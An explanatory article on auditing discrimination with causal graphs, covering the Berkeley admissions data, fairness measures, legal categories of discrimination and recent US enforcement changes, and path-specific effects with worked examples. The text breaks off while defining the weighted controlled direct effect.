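# Auditing discrimination with causal graphs: path-specific effects and local causal discovery with LD3

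## Why a gap between groups does not show how it arose

An audit for discrimination examines whether a protected attribute, like sex, race or religion, influences decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job, a university place or a donated liver. Such audits usually start from a gap between groups. For example, a lender approves one group more often than another. The gap alone does not show why, because it can arise in different ways. The lender may respond to the attribute itself, or the attribute may affect something else the lender uses, such as income or address. The attribute and the decision may also only share a cause, in which case they are correlated even though the attribute does not influence the decision.

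Causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows represent direct causal influence, distinguish the different ways a gap can arise. An auditor who has the graph can use path-specific effects to estimate how much of the gap arises through each path. The graph is often unknown, so causal discovery algorithms are used to estimate it from data. One such algorithm, LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination), searches only for the direct causes of the decision.

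### Reading a causal graph

Here, X is the protected attribute and Y is the decision or outcome under audit. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B even if every other variable in the diagram stayed the same, and A is then called a parent of B. Whether A is a parent of B depends on which variables the diagram includes. Smoke is a parent of evacuation in a diagram with only those two variables, but if the fire alarm is added between them, the alarm becomes the parent of evacuation instead.

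A mediator (M) passes one variable's influence on to another. Late coffee reduces sleep, and lost sleep slows reactions the next day. A confounder (C) is a common cause of two variables. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and sunburn, so the two rise together though neither affects the other. A collider is a variable with two causes, such as a car's failure to start, which can result from a flat battery or an empty tank.

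Holding a variable fixed means comparing only cases that have the same value of it. Holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks the path through it. Among people who slept equally badly, coffee no longer predicts reaction times, provided that coffee works only through sleep. Among equally hot days, ice cream no longer predicts sunburn. A path through a collider is already blocked, and holding the collider fixed opens it. Battery charge and fuel level are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Holding fixed an effect of the collider, such as a call to the breakdown service, also opens the path, but more weakly. It is therefore bad advice to control for every available variable.

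An auditor also needs to distinguish observing a value from setting it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution that would result if someone set X to x for everybody. Setting a value in this way is called an intervention, and "do" is called the do-operator. An intervention on X deletes every arrow into X from the graph, because the usual causes of X no longer determine its value. The arrows out of X stay in place.

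### The Berkeley admissions figures

The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analysed 12,763 applications to 101 departments. Berkeley admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. If men and women had been equally likely to get in, 277 more women would have been admitted, and a shortfall that large would almost never arise by chance.

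Departments make these decisions, so the next step was to look for the ones responsible. Sixteen departments either had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Of the remaining 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. These departmental results did not explain the overall shortfall of 277 women.

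They had disappeared because men and women applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues illustrated this with two invented departments. "Machismatics" receives 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. "Social warfare" receives 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women, though neither department treats the sexes differently. Such a reversal or disappearance is called Simpson's paradox. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women admitted to each real department and added up the results, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected, 1,493 against 1,433.

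The six largest departments, with over a third of all applicants, have a pattern that is easy to see by eye. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give these figures:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
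| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Freedman and colleagues calculated that the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions.

In the causal graph, department is a mediator on the path sex → department → admission. Holding department fixed blocks that path, so any remaining association between sex and admission comes from the direct arrow sex → admission. That association is very small and mostly favours women.

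That reading holds only if department choice and admission have no hidden common cause. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel soon after the article appeared, giving the applicant's state of residence as an example of such a cause. With a hidden cause in the graph, department becomes a collider (sex → department ← hidden cause), and comparing applicants within a department opens a path from sex to admission through the hidden cause. Suppose half of a department's male applicants are highly skilled, and the committee admits 80% of those men and 40% of the others, or 60% of the men overall. Suppose also that only highly skilled women apply, and the committee admits 60% of them. The admission rates are equal, yet every woman's chance is 20 points below that of an equally skilled man. Bickel and colleagues had excluded such cases by assuming that male and female applicants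 within a discipline are equally qualified, an assumption they called "clearly false in its most extensive sense".

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the six large departments, allowing for such a hidden cause. Even with a hidden cause, some patterns in the data would rule out a model in which sex has no direct effect on admission. To check for them in a given department, one calculates the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and takes the larger. One then does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, and adds the two numbers. If sex has no direct effect, the sum cannot exceed 1. The largest sum in the Berkeley data is about 0.32, for department C (calculated from the table above). A model with no direct effect therefore fits the data, but so do models with a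 direct effect, and the paper concludes that fairness is "undecidable" from the available data. Because applicants were spread over six departments, the limit was hard to exceed, so passing this test is only weak evidence that sex had no direct effect.

Even if we knew the direct effect of sex on admission exactly, we could still disagree about whether the path through department is fair. The 1975 article concluded that the committees were fair on the whole and that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Schools may have steered girls away from mathematics, which the article treated as important. But some departments may also have been known for treating women badly, the university may have given too few places to the subjects women chose, or women may have preferred English. Each of these explanations follows the path sex → department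 → admission and would produce the same admission figures. The figures therefore can't show which of them happened or who is responsible, and whether the path is fair depends on both.

### One table, two causal stories

At Berkeley everyone at least agreed on the direction of the arrows, since nobody changes sex by applying to a department. Often even that is uncertain. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants from two religious groups of equal size, half of them living in district 1 and half elsewhere:

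| Religion (X) | District (M) | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | District 1 | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Group 1 | Elsewhere | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Group 0 | District 1 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Group 0 | Elsewhere | 400 | 120 | 30% |

The lender approves 310 of the 500 people in group 1 and 190 of the 500 in group 0, or 62% against 38%.

Suppose religion affects where people live, because they settle near their congregation. The graph is the chain X → M → Y. If an intervention gave everyone the religion of group 1, 80% would live in district 1, and approval would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. With the religion of group 0, approval would be 38%. The entire 24-point gap is an indirect effect of religion through district.

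Now suppose that district shapes religion, because families adopt the faith of the place where they live. The graph is the fork X ← M → Y. Changing someone's religion no longer changes where they live. Half the population lives in district 1 regardless of religion, so setting everyone's religion to either value gives an approval rate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%. The effect of X on Y is zero, and the 24-point gap is entirely spurious.

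Both stories produce exactly the same table, and data on ten million more applicants would only give the same percentages more precisely. In both, moving a person into district 1 raises the chance of approval from 30% to 70%, and a lender who stopped using the district would close the gap. But religion affects loan decisions in only one of the stories. To determine whether religion had an effect, an auditor needs information from outside the table, such as that applicants had their religion from birth and chose their address as adults. Even then, a hidden cause of both religion and address, such as the parents' country of origin, could produce the association between them.

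Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. They are equivalent only in the sense that independence tests cannot tell them apart. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes such a class as all the causal structures that can generate the same probability distribution. The chain and the fork belong to the same class because both imply that religion and approval are unrelated once district is fixed, as the matching rates in the table confirm, and neither implies any other independence. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave the general rule that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders, which are patterns A → B ← C in which A and C are not directly linked.

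By this rule, the reversed chain Y → M → X also belongs to the class, although timing rules it out, since a loan decision cannot determine where the applicant already lived. The collider X → M ← Y has the same links but does not belong, because it implies that religion and approval are unrelated in the population as a whole, and the gap between 62% and 38% contradicts this. Data can therefore rule out some graphs, but they rule out fewer as links are added. When all three arrows are present, as in the usual Berkeley graph, the graph implies no independence to test, so no table could contradict it.

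Questions about individuals are even harder to answer. An auditor may ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened to the same applicant with a different religion, but nobody observes both outcomes for one person. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observational data alone almost never determine the distribution of such counterfactuals.

### What statistical fairness measures can detect

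The best-known fairness measures use only the table. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = 0), but the rates in the loan example differ by 24 percentage points. A selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, here 38/62, or 0.61. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as a sign of adverse impact in hiring. The legal meaning of adverse impact is a separate matter. Berkeley's campus-wide ratio in 1973 was 0.78. The rule's standing may change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring.

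Checking equalized odds requires one more column in the loan table, the true outcome that the decision-maker tries to predict, such as whether a borrower would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the measure, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and again among people who would default. Suppose 80% of applicants in district 1 and 50% of those elsewhere would repay, whatever their religion, and approval within a district is unrelated to repayment. The lender then approves 65% of the would-be repayers in group 1 and 41% in group 0. Among would-be defaulters, the rates are 55% and 34%. Equalized odds fails by exactly the same margins in the chain and in the fork.

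Any formula gives the same result for the same data, even if the data could have arisen in different ways. Hardt and colleagues showed that this limits their own measure, using two hypothetical credit scores. The first combines an applicant's financial record with group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. The second is just the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and affects repayment. Many people would call the first profiling but see nothing directly discriminatory in the second. Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those three variables must give the same result for both. Adding the input features to the data does not help much unless somebody knows what they mean and can make causal assumptions about them.

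An attribute can also affect a decision when there is no gap between groups. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical automated system for firing teachers, which is suspected of discriminating by the initial level of a teacher's class. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes are weak or strong, so demographic parity holds. But school location is a confounder. Weak classes are mostly in low-income districts, where the system rarely fires anyone. In high-income districts, it fires 25% of teachers with weak classes and under 7% of those with strong ones. The system would fire 13% of teachers if all were assigned weak classes, compared with 4.4% if all were assigned strong ones.

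Still, these measures are easy to compute and require no graph. They are often all an outsider can compute, since, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the formula behind a score and the data used to build it are often not public. They are best used to flag where to look and to notice when something changes. The Berkeley inquiry began with a raw gap. Bickel and colleagues then traced the department-adjusted count of women back to 1969 and found deviations too small to distinguish from chance until 1973. Screening many units at once requires a correction for chance. In 1973, the department with the strongest bias against women had a result that would occur by chance 69 times in 100,000 in a department picked beforehand, but about 57 times in 1,000 as the worst result among 85 departments. Bickel and colleagues still thought this probability low enough to justify a closer look.

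## Framing the audit: the attribute, the decision and the unfair paths

An auditor who has found a gap still has to choose the groups to compare, the decision to examine, the variables that come before it and the paths that count as unfair. Changing any of these choices can change the audit's result.

A hypothetical delivery company is hiring drivers. Applicants give their name, age, home address, driving experience and any criminal record on a form. A recruiter reads the forms and decides whom to interview. The company interviews a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants, and an auditor has to find out whether it is discriminating.

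### Choices to make before any calculation

The protected attribute is race, but that could mean the race an applicant would report on a census form or the race the recruiter infers from the application. These are usually the same, but when they differ, only the inferred race can affect a recruiter who has never met the applicant.

The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. One example in *Causal Fairness Analysis* compares white people with everyone else, which keeps X to two values. But pooling groups can hide a gap. Suppose the company interviewed 40% of white applicants, 30% of Black applicants and 50% of Asian applicants, and equal numbers of Black and Asian people applied. The interview rate for the pooled group would be 40%, the same as for white applicants.

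An audit needs to specify when the decision was made, because only variables that come before the decision can be mediators. If the audit concerns job offers, the interview is a mediator, and any bias in the invitations appears as an indirect effect even though the same company made both decisions. If the audit concerns invitations, the interview score comes too late to be a mediator, and holding it fixed would be a mistake. Neither audit covers people who never applied, which is a separate problem of selection into the data.

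Every other variable needs a date too. A criminal record declared on the form can affect the invitation, but a background check run after the interview cannot. The list of variables also determines what "direct" means. Suppose the recruiter rejects applicants with names that sound Black. This appears as the indirect path race → name → interview if the data include names, and as the direct arrow race → interview if they don't. Both graphs can be correct, but an auditor who treats name as an ordinary mediator and reports no direct effect could clear a recruiter who is sorting applicants by race.

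### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow is harder than listing the variables. For example, living in a heavily policed district may lead to a criminal record, but a record may also limit where someone can rent. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* avoids this problem by using the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into four groups and leaves the arrows inside each group unspecified. The groups are X, Y, the confounders C, which X does not affect, and the mediators M, which X may affect.

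The model has arrows from X to M and Y, from C to M and Y, and from M to Y. A two-headed arrow between X and C represents an association with an unspecified source. Either C or M can be empty.

To simplify a detailed graph to this form, the auditor picks X and Y, then checks whether X could affect each remaining variable. For the delivery company, race does not change anyone's age, but the Black and white applicants may differ in age, so age goes into C. Name, address, driving experience and criminal record go into M. The Berkeley graph has no confounders and one mediator, department. For a recidivism score used in Florida, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex into C, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge into M.

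An arrow in a causal graph only allows for a direct effect, while a missing arrow rules one out. The standard fairness model includes almost every arrow that the order of events permits, so its assumptions are about what it leaves out. The most demanding assumption is that no hidden variable affects two of the model's groups of variables, except for any that link X and C. This would be false for the delivery company if the recruiter knew from references which applicants were reliable, reliability also helped people stay in driving jobs, and the data did not record reliability.

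Researchers can disagree about whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, while Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, treat address as a mediator. As in the loan example, the choice determines whether the part of the gap that comes from address counts as an effect of race.

The model is enough to separate direct, indirect and spurious effects, but it gives a single indirect effect for all the mediators together. Suppose Black applicants lose 10 percentage points because of where they live and gain 10 because they have more driving experience. If the two effects simply add up, the indirect effect is zero, just as it would be for a company that used neither variable. To tell the two companies apart, the auditor has to split M, which requires knowing more about the arrows among the mediators and deciding which ones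 the company may use.

### Legal categories for the paths

US employment law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means acting against someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from doing. Disparate impact concerns a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised this second theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither.

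*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. If the disparity is a gap in interview rates, for example, the applicant has to identify the practice that produced it, such as a rule on criminal records. The four-fifths rule is a common screen at this stage. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

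*Causal Fairness Analysis* links disparate treatment to the direct effect, because courts ask whether a similar person from another group would have fared better. Disparate impact covers the other paths, except those that business necessity justifies. Researchers often call the unjustified paths redlining, after the 1930s maps that marked many Black neighbourhoods in red as poor risks for mortgages. In their hiring audit, Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as business necessity, and they treat name and address as redlining. They note that other divisions are possible and that the interpretation depends on the legal and social setting.

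The UK's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's Race Equality Directive similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of the protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Employers generally can't justify direct discrimination this way, although UK law makes an exception for age.

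### Where paths and legal categories come apart

Suppose the recruiter rejects everyone from one district. The path is race → address → interview. If the recruiter does this out of worry about late arrivals, it is at most disparate impact. If the recruiter picked the district because most of its residents are Black, it is intentional discrimination, and so disparate treatment. The interview data could be identical in both cases, because the recruiter's reason for adopting the rule is not a variable in the graph.

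The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and that it could otherwise be indirect discrimination. It left the Bulgarian court to determine the company's reason.

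In the UK, using a proxy can be direct discrimination even without a bad motive. Eastleigh's council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only Mr James had to pay. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, although in a causal graph the effect of sex passes through a mediator, pension status.

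Disparate treatment can also occur when a person's race has no effect on that person's result. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. This denied promotion to everyone who had passed, whatever their race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court found disparate treatment because the department had acted on the racial pattern of the results. A causal graph for data with one row per applicant cannot represent that pattern.

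Disparate impact does not correspond exactly to indirect effects either. If race and address are associated only through a common cause, a rule that uses address still excludes more Black applicants, and a court could find disparate impact even though race has no causal effect on the decision. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil-service test that fewer ethnic-minority and older candidates passed. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did.

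A path-specific estimate is therefore evidence about how a gap arose, but it does not establish the legal category. For that, an auditor may also need emails, earlier drafts of a policy or testimony about why someone adopted it.

### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies in the US have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told all federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme.

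The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the responsible agency in employment. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025) describes that directive, one of the agency's first steps. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's hiring guidelines were unconstitutional. In the Office's view, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparate impact should be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination. The Office uses New Haven to argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Supreme Court accepted such liability in *Griggs* because a needless requirement can keep a group out of jobs even if nobody intends it to.

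The retreat extends to lending. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule, in effect since July 21, 2026, that removes disparate impact from the main federal regulation on equal access to credit. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact.

Title VII has not changed. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, so a rejected driver can still sue the delivery company. The hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule were also still in force in June.

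Several disputes are now before the courts. Two non-profit organisations sued over the lending rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which lenders argue forces them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The government has also lost an attempt to end a bank's redlining settlement (Martinez, 2026, *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal*). An audit report for a US company should therefore state which law it applies and on what date.

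### Who decides whether a path is fair

An audit's conclusion can depend on whether the path race → criminal record → interview is labelled fair or unfair. In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance on such records, citing the higher arrest and conviction rates of Black and Hispanic men. It warned that an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime, and it advised employers to consider the seriousness of the offence, the time since then and the nature of the job. A blanket ban on applicants with records was therefore suspect. The Office of Legal Counsel now treats background checks as presumptively job-related, and the EEOC voted on October 28, 2026 to rescind the 2012 guidance with immediate effect. An auditor who followed official guidance could therefore draw different conclusions from the same hiring data in 2013 and in November 2026.

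Someone who considers the path fair can argue that the company sends drivers to people's homes with valuable goods, that a conviction reflects something the applicant did, and that the company has no control over the police. Someone who considers it unfair can answer that police patrol some districts more heavily, so two people who behaved the same way can have different records. By relying on the record, the company extends the effect of unequal policing to employment.

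Some of this disagreement is about facts that data could establish, such as whether drivers with old convictions steal more often, or whether arrests reflect conduct equally well in both groups. A variable that looks relevant can also measure the wrong thing. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a US health-risk tool that used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care cost less. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%.

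People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the path is unfair, and more precise estimates would not settle the disagreement. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe several contrasts from political philosophy that help to explain why. One is between judging the procedure and judging its results. Another is between a local view, which covers only the company and its applicants, and a broader view that includes the effects on society. A company that treats equal records equally has met its duty on a local, procedural view, but on a broader view it may also have a duty not to pass on a disadvantage that others created, even when doing so is against its own interests.

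The auditor should therefore record the path labels, and who chose them, before estimating anything. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to call a path legitimate after finding that it accounts for most of the gap. If a label is disputed, the auditor can report the result under each label.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these paths start at X, and their effects are defined by what would happen if X changed. Critics object that nobody could change an applicant's race without changing anything else about the person.

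Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that researchers who look for the effect of race treat it like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical people. In her view, race is a position in a social system and consists partly of the neighbourhoods, opportunities and expectations that come with it. If researchers match two people on all of these, the remaining difference is closer to skin colour than to race. She thinks identifying discrimination requires an account of what the category means in a society and why acting on it in a given way is wrong.

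*What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applied the argument to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means an intervention can change one mechanism and leave the others intact. Modularity fails if one variable partly constitutes another. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, but his death doesn't cause her widowhood the way a virus causes a fever, and no intervention could change one without the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are, in this sense, parts of sex as a social status. If the same is true of race and segregated housing, the arrow race → address is a mistake, and so is asking what would happen if race changed while address stayed fixed.

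Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, emphasised that such a question can have several meanings. To answer "Would this driver have got an interview if she were white?", we could imagine her with a different name on the form, with different parents, or in a country with a different racial history. The answers may differ, and choosing between them requires a theory of what race is.

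The objection is most serious when an auditor changes race while holding a long list of socially loaded mediators fixed, and less serious when the auditor changes only what the recruiter sees. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) based their reply on this narrower change. They treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause and assume its influence begins at the moment of first perception. Researchers can manipulate perceptions. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interview.

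This reply works for the direct effect on a particular decision, which is what most disparate-treatment claims require, but not for the indirect effects. The applicant's address, experience and criminal record were in place before the recruiter read the form, so they become background variables instead of mediators, and the analysis no longer covers how race shaped them. If software screens the forms without any information about race, there is no perception to change, even if the software weighs address heavily. Names also suggest social class, so an experiment that varies names may not isolate the perception of race.

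In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, argued that a variable's effect can be meaningful even if nobody can manipulate the variable, because the effect has implications for interventions that people can carry out. This addresses the complaint that changing someone's race is impractical, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the graph itself misrepresents what race and sex are.

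Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, avoided changing race altogether. They asked how much of a racial gap would remain if an intervention equalised something else, such as socioeconomic status. Suppose the delivery company has these figures:

| Applicants | Share with a criminal record | Interviewed, no record | Interviewed, with record | Interviewed overall |
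|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Black | 30% | 40% | 10% | 31% |

The gap is 15 points. If only 10% of Black applicants had records, the company would interview 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% of them, and the gap would fall to 9 points. This result makes sense without imagining a Black applicant as white, and it is useful to someone considering whether to seal old records. The calculation still assumes that the record itself lowers the chance of an interview, rather than some hidden difference between people with and without one. VanderWeele and Robinson also discussed a stronger reading that divides race into components such as skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context, but it requires that an intervention could change each component.

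The calculation cannot show that discrimination caused the remaining 9 points. They could come from the recruiter's reaction to race, from the use of addresses, or from differences in age and driving experience that the intervention did not change.

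## Measuring direct, indirect and spurious effects

After choosing the groups, the decision and the variables, an auditor can measure how much of a gap arises through each kind of path. Several measures exist, and they can give different numbers for the same employer.

Suppose an employer is considering men and women for a job. Some applicants hold a relevant qualification, which is the only mediator:

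| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 60% | 30% |
| Hired, if qualified | 70% | 50% |
| Hired, if not qualified | 30% | 30% |
| Hired overall | 54% | 36% |

Nothing confounds these figures, so the rates in the table equal the rates that interventions would produce. Men are the reference group, x₀, and women are the comparison group, x₁, so a negative effect is a disadvantage for women.

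The total effect (TE) is the change in the average outcome when an intervention changes X for everyone:

TE = E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]

E is the average, which for a yes-or-no decision is the hiring rate. Here the total effect is 36% − 54% = −18 percentage points. It combines the employer's treatment of qualified women with the fact that fewer women are qualified.

### Fixing the mediator at one value

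The controlled direct effect (CDE) removes the influence of qualifications by giving everyone the same value of the mediator, m:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(X = x₁, M = m)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀, M = m)]

The controlled direct effect is defined separately for each value of m. In the example, it is 50% − 70% = −20 percentage points if everyone is qualified and 30% − 30% = 0 if nobody is. An auditor can use these values to see where the employer treats men and women differently.

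They also predict the effect of a policy that fixes the mediator. If a training scheme gave every applicant the qualification, the gap would grow from 18 points to 20, because more women would be in the group where the employer discriminates.

The controlled direct effect cannot be used to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts. Subtracting it (−20 points) from the total effect (−18 points) would leave an "indirect effect" of +2 points, which would wrongly imply that women benefit from being qualified less often.

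### Leaving each person's mediator alone

For many audits, the relevant comparison keeps each applicant's own qualifications rather than giving everyone the same ones. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) expressed this test as a formula that leaves each applicant's qualifications unchanged.

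The formula needs some extra notation. Y(x, m) is the outcome a person would have if X were set to x and M to m, and M(x) is the value their mediator would take if X were set to x. Y(x) is short for Y(x, M(x)), the outcome when the mediator responds normally. The natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are:

NDE = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

NIE = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

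In Pearl's reading, the natural direct effect is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it.

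In the example, 60% of men are qualified, and treating them as women would lower their chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. The other 40% would see no change, so the natural direct effect is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −12 percentage points. For the natural indirect effect, the share of men who are qualified would fall from 60% to 30%. Each man who lost the qualification would have a 30% chance of being hired instead of 70%, so the effect is 0.3 × (−40) = −12 percentage points.

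### Why the two effects do not add up

The two natural effects sum to −24 points, but the total effect is only −18. The hiring rates for every combination of treatment and qualifications explain the difference:

| | With men's qualifications | With women's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 54% | 42% |
| Treated as women | 42% | 36% |

Both natural effects start from the 54% in the top left. The direct effect is the drop to 42% from moving down, and the indirect effect is the drop to 42% from moving across. Reaching the actual rate for women takes both moves, and the second lowers the rate by only 6 points, to 36%. The second drop is smaller because being treated as a woman does not further reduce the chances of someone without the qualification. Adding the two effects therefore gives 24 points instead of the actual 18, because it counts 6 points twice.

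Pearl's theorem gives the correct sum, which uses the indirect effect of the reverse change, from women to men. If women had men's qualifications but employers still treated them as women, their hiring rate would rise from 36% to 42%, an effect of +6 points. Subtracting this from the natural direct effect gives the total:

TE = NDE(men to women) − NIE(women to men) = −12 − 6 = −18

The theorem also holds with the direct and indirect effects swapped. The indirect effect from men to women is −12 points and the direct effect from women to men is +6, so the total is again −12 − 6 = −18. The direct effect accounts for two-thirds of the total in the first version and one-third in the second. Both versions are correct, so an auditor who reports that "two-thirds of the gap is direct" needs to say which group was the starting point.

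The choice can favour one side in a dispute. If women are suing, the natural comparison is between the rate at which the employer hired them and the rate at which it would have hired them if it had treated them as men with the same qualifications. That difference is 6 points. The 12-point figure measures how much men's hiring rate would fall if the employer treated them as women, which is not the women's complaint.

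The problem disappears if the employer penalises women equally whatever their qualifications. Suppose it hired 60% of qualified women and 20% of unqualified women, in both cases 10 points below the rate for men with the same qualifications. The direct effect would be −10 and the indirect effect −12, and the total would be −22 from either starting point. Linear models assume that effects are constant in this way. Zhang and Bareinboim's technical report (2017, revised 2022) gives the formulas for such models. The direct effect of a one-unit change in X is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X, M and C. The indirect effect is the coefficient of M in that regression multiplied by the coefficient of X in a regression of M on X and C. If the employer's penalty varies with qualifications, an auditor who uses these formulas will get effects that add up to the total but may not describe the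 employer's behaviour.

### The same direct effects with different weights

The natural direct effect of −12 is an average of the two controlled direct effects, −20 and 0, weighted by the share of men at each level of qualification. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats the natural direct effect as a special case of a "standardized" direct effect, in which the analyst chooses the distribution of the mediator and therefore the weights.

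The weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE) uses the distribution in the whole population:

WCDE = Σ CDE(m) × P(m), summed over all values of m

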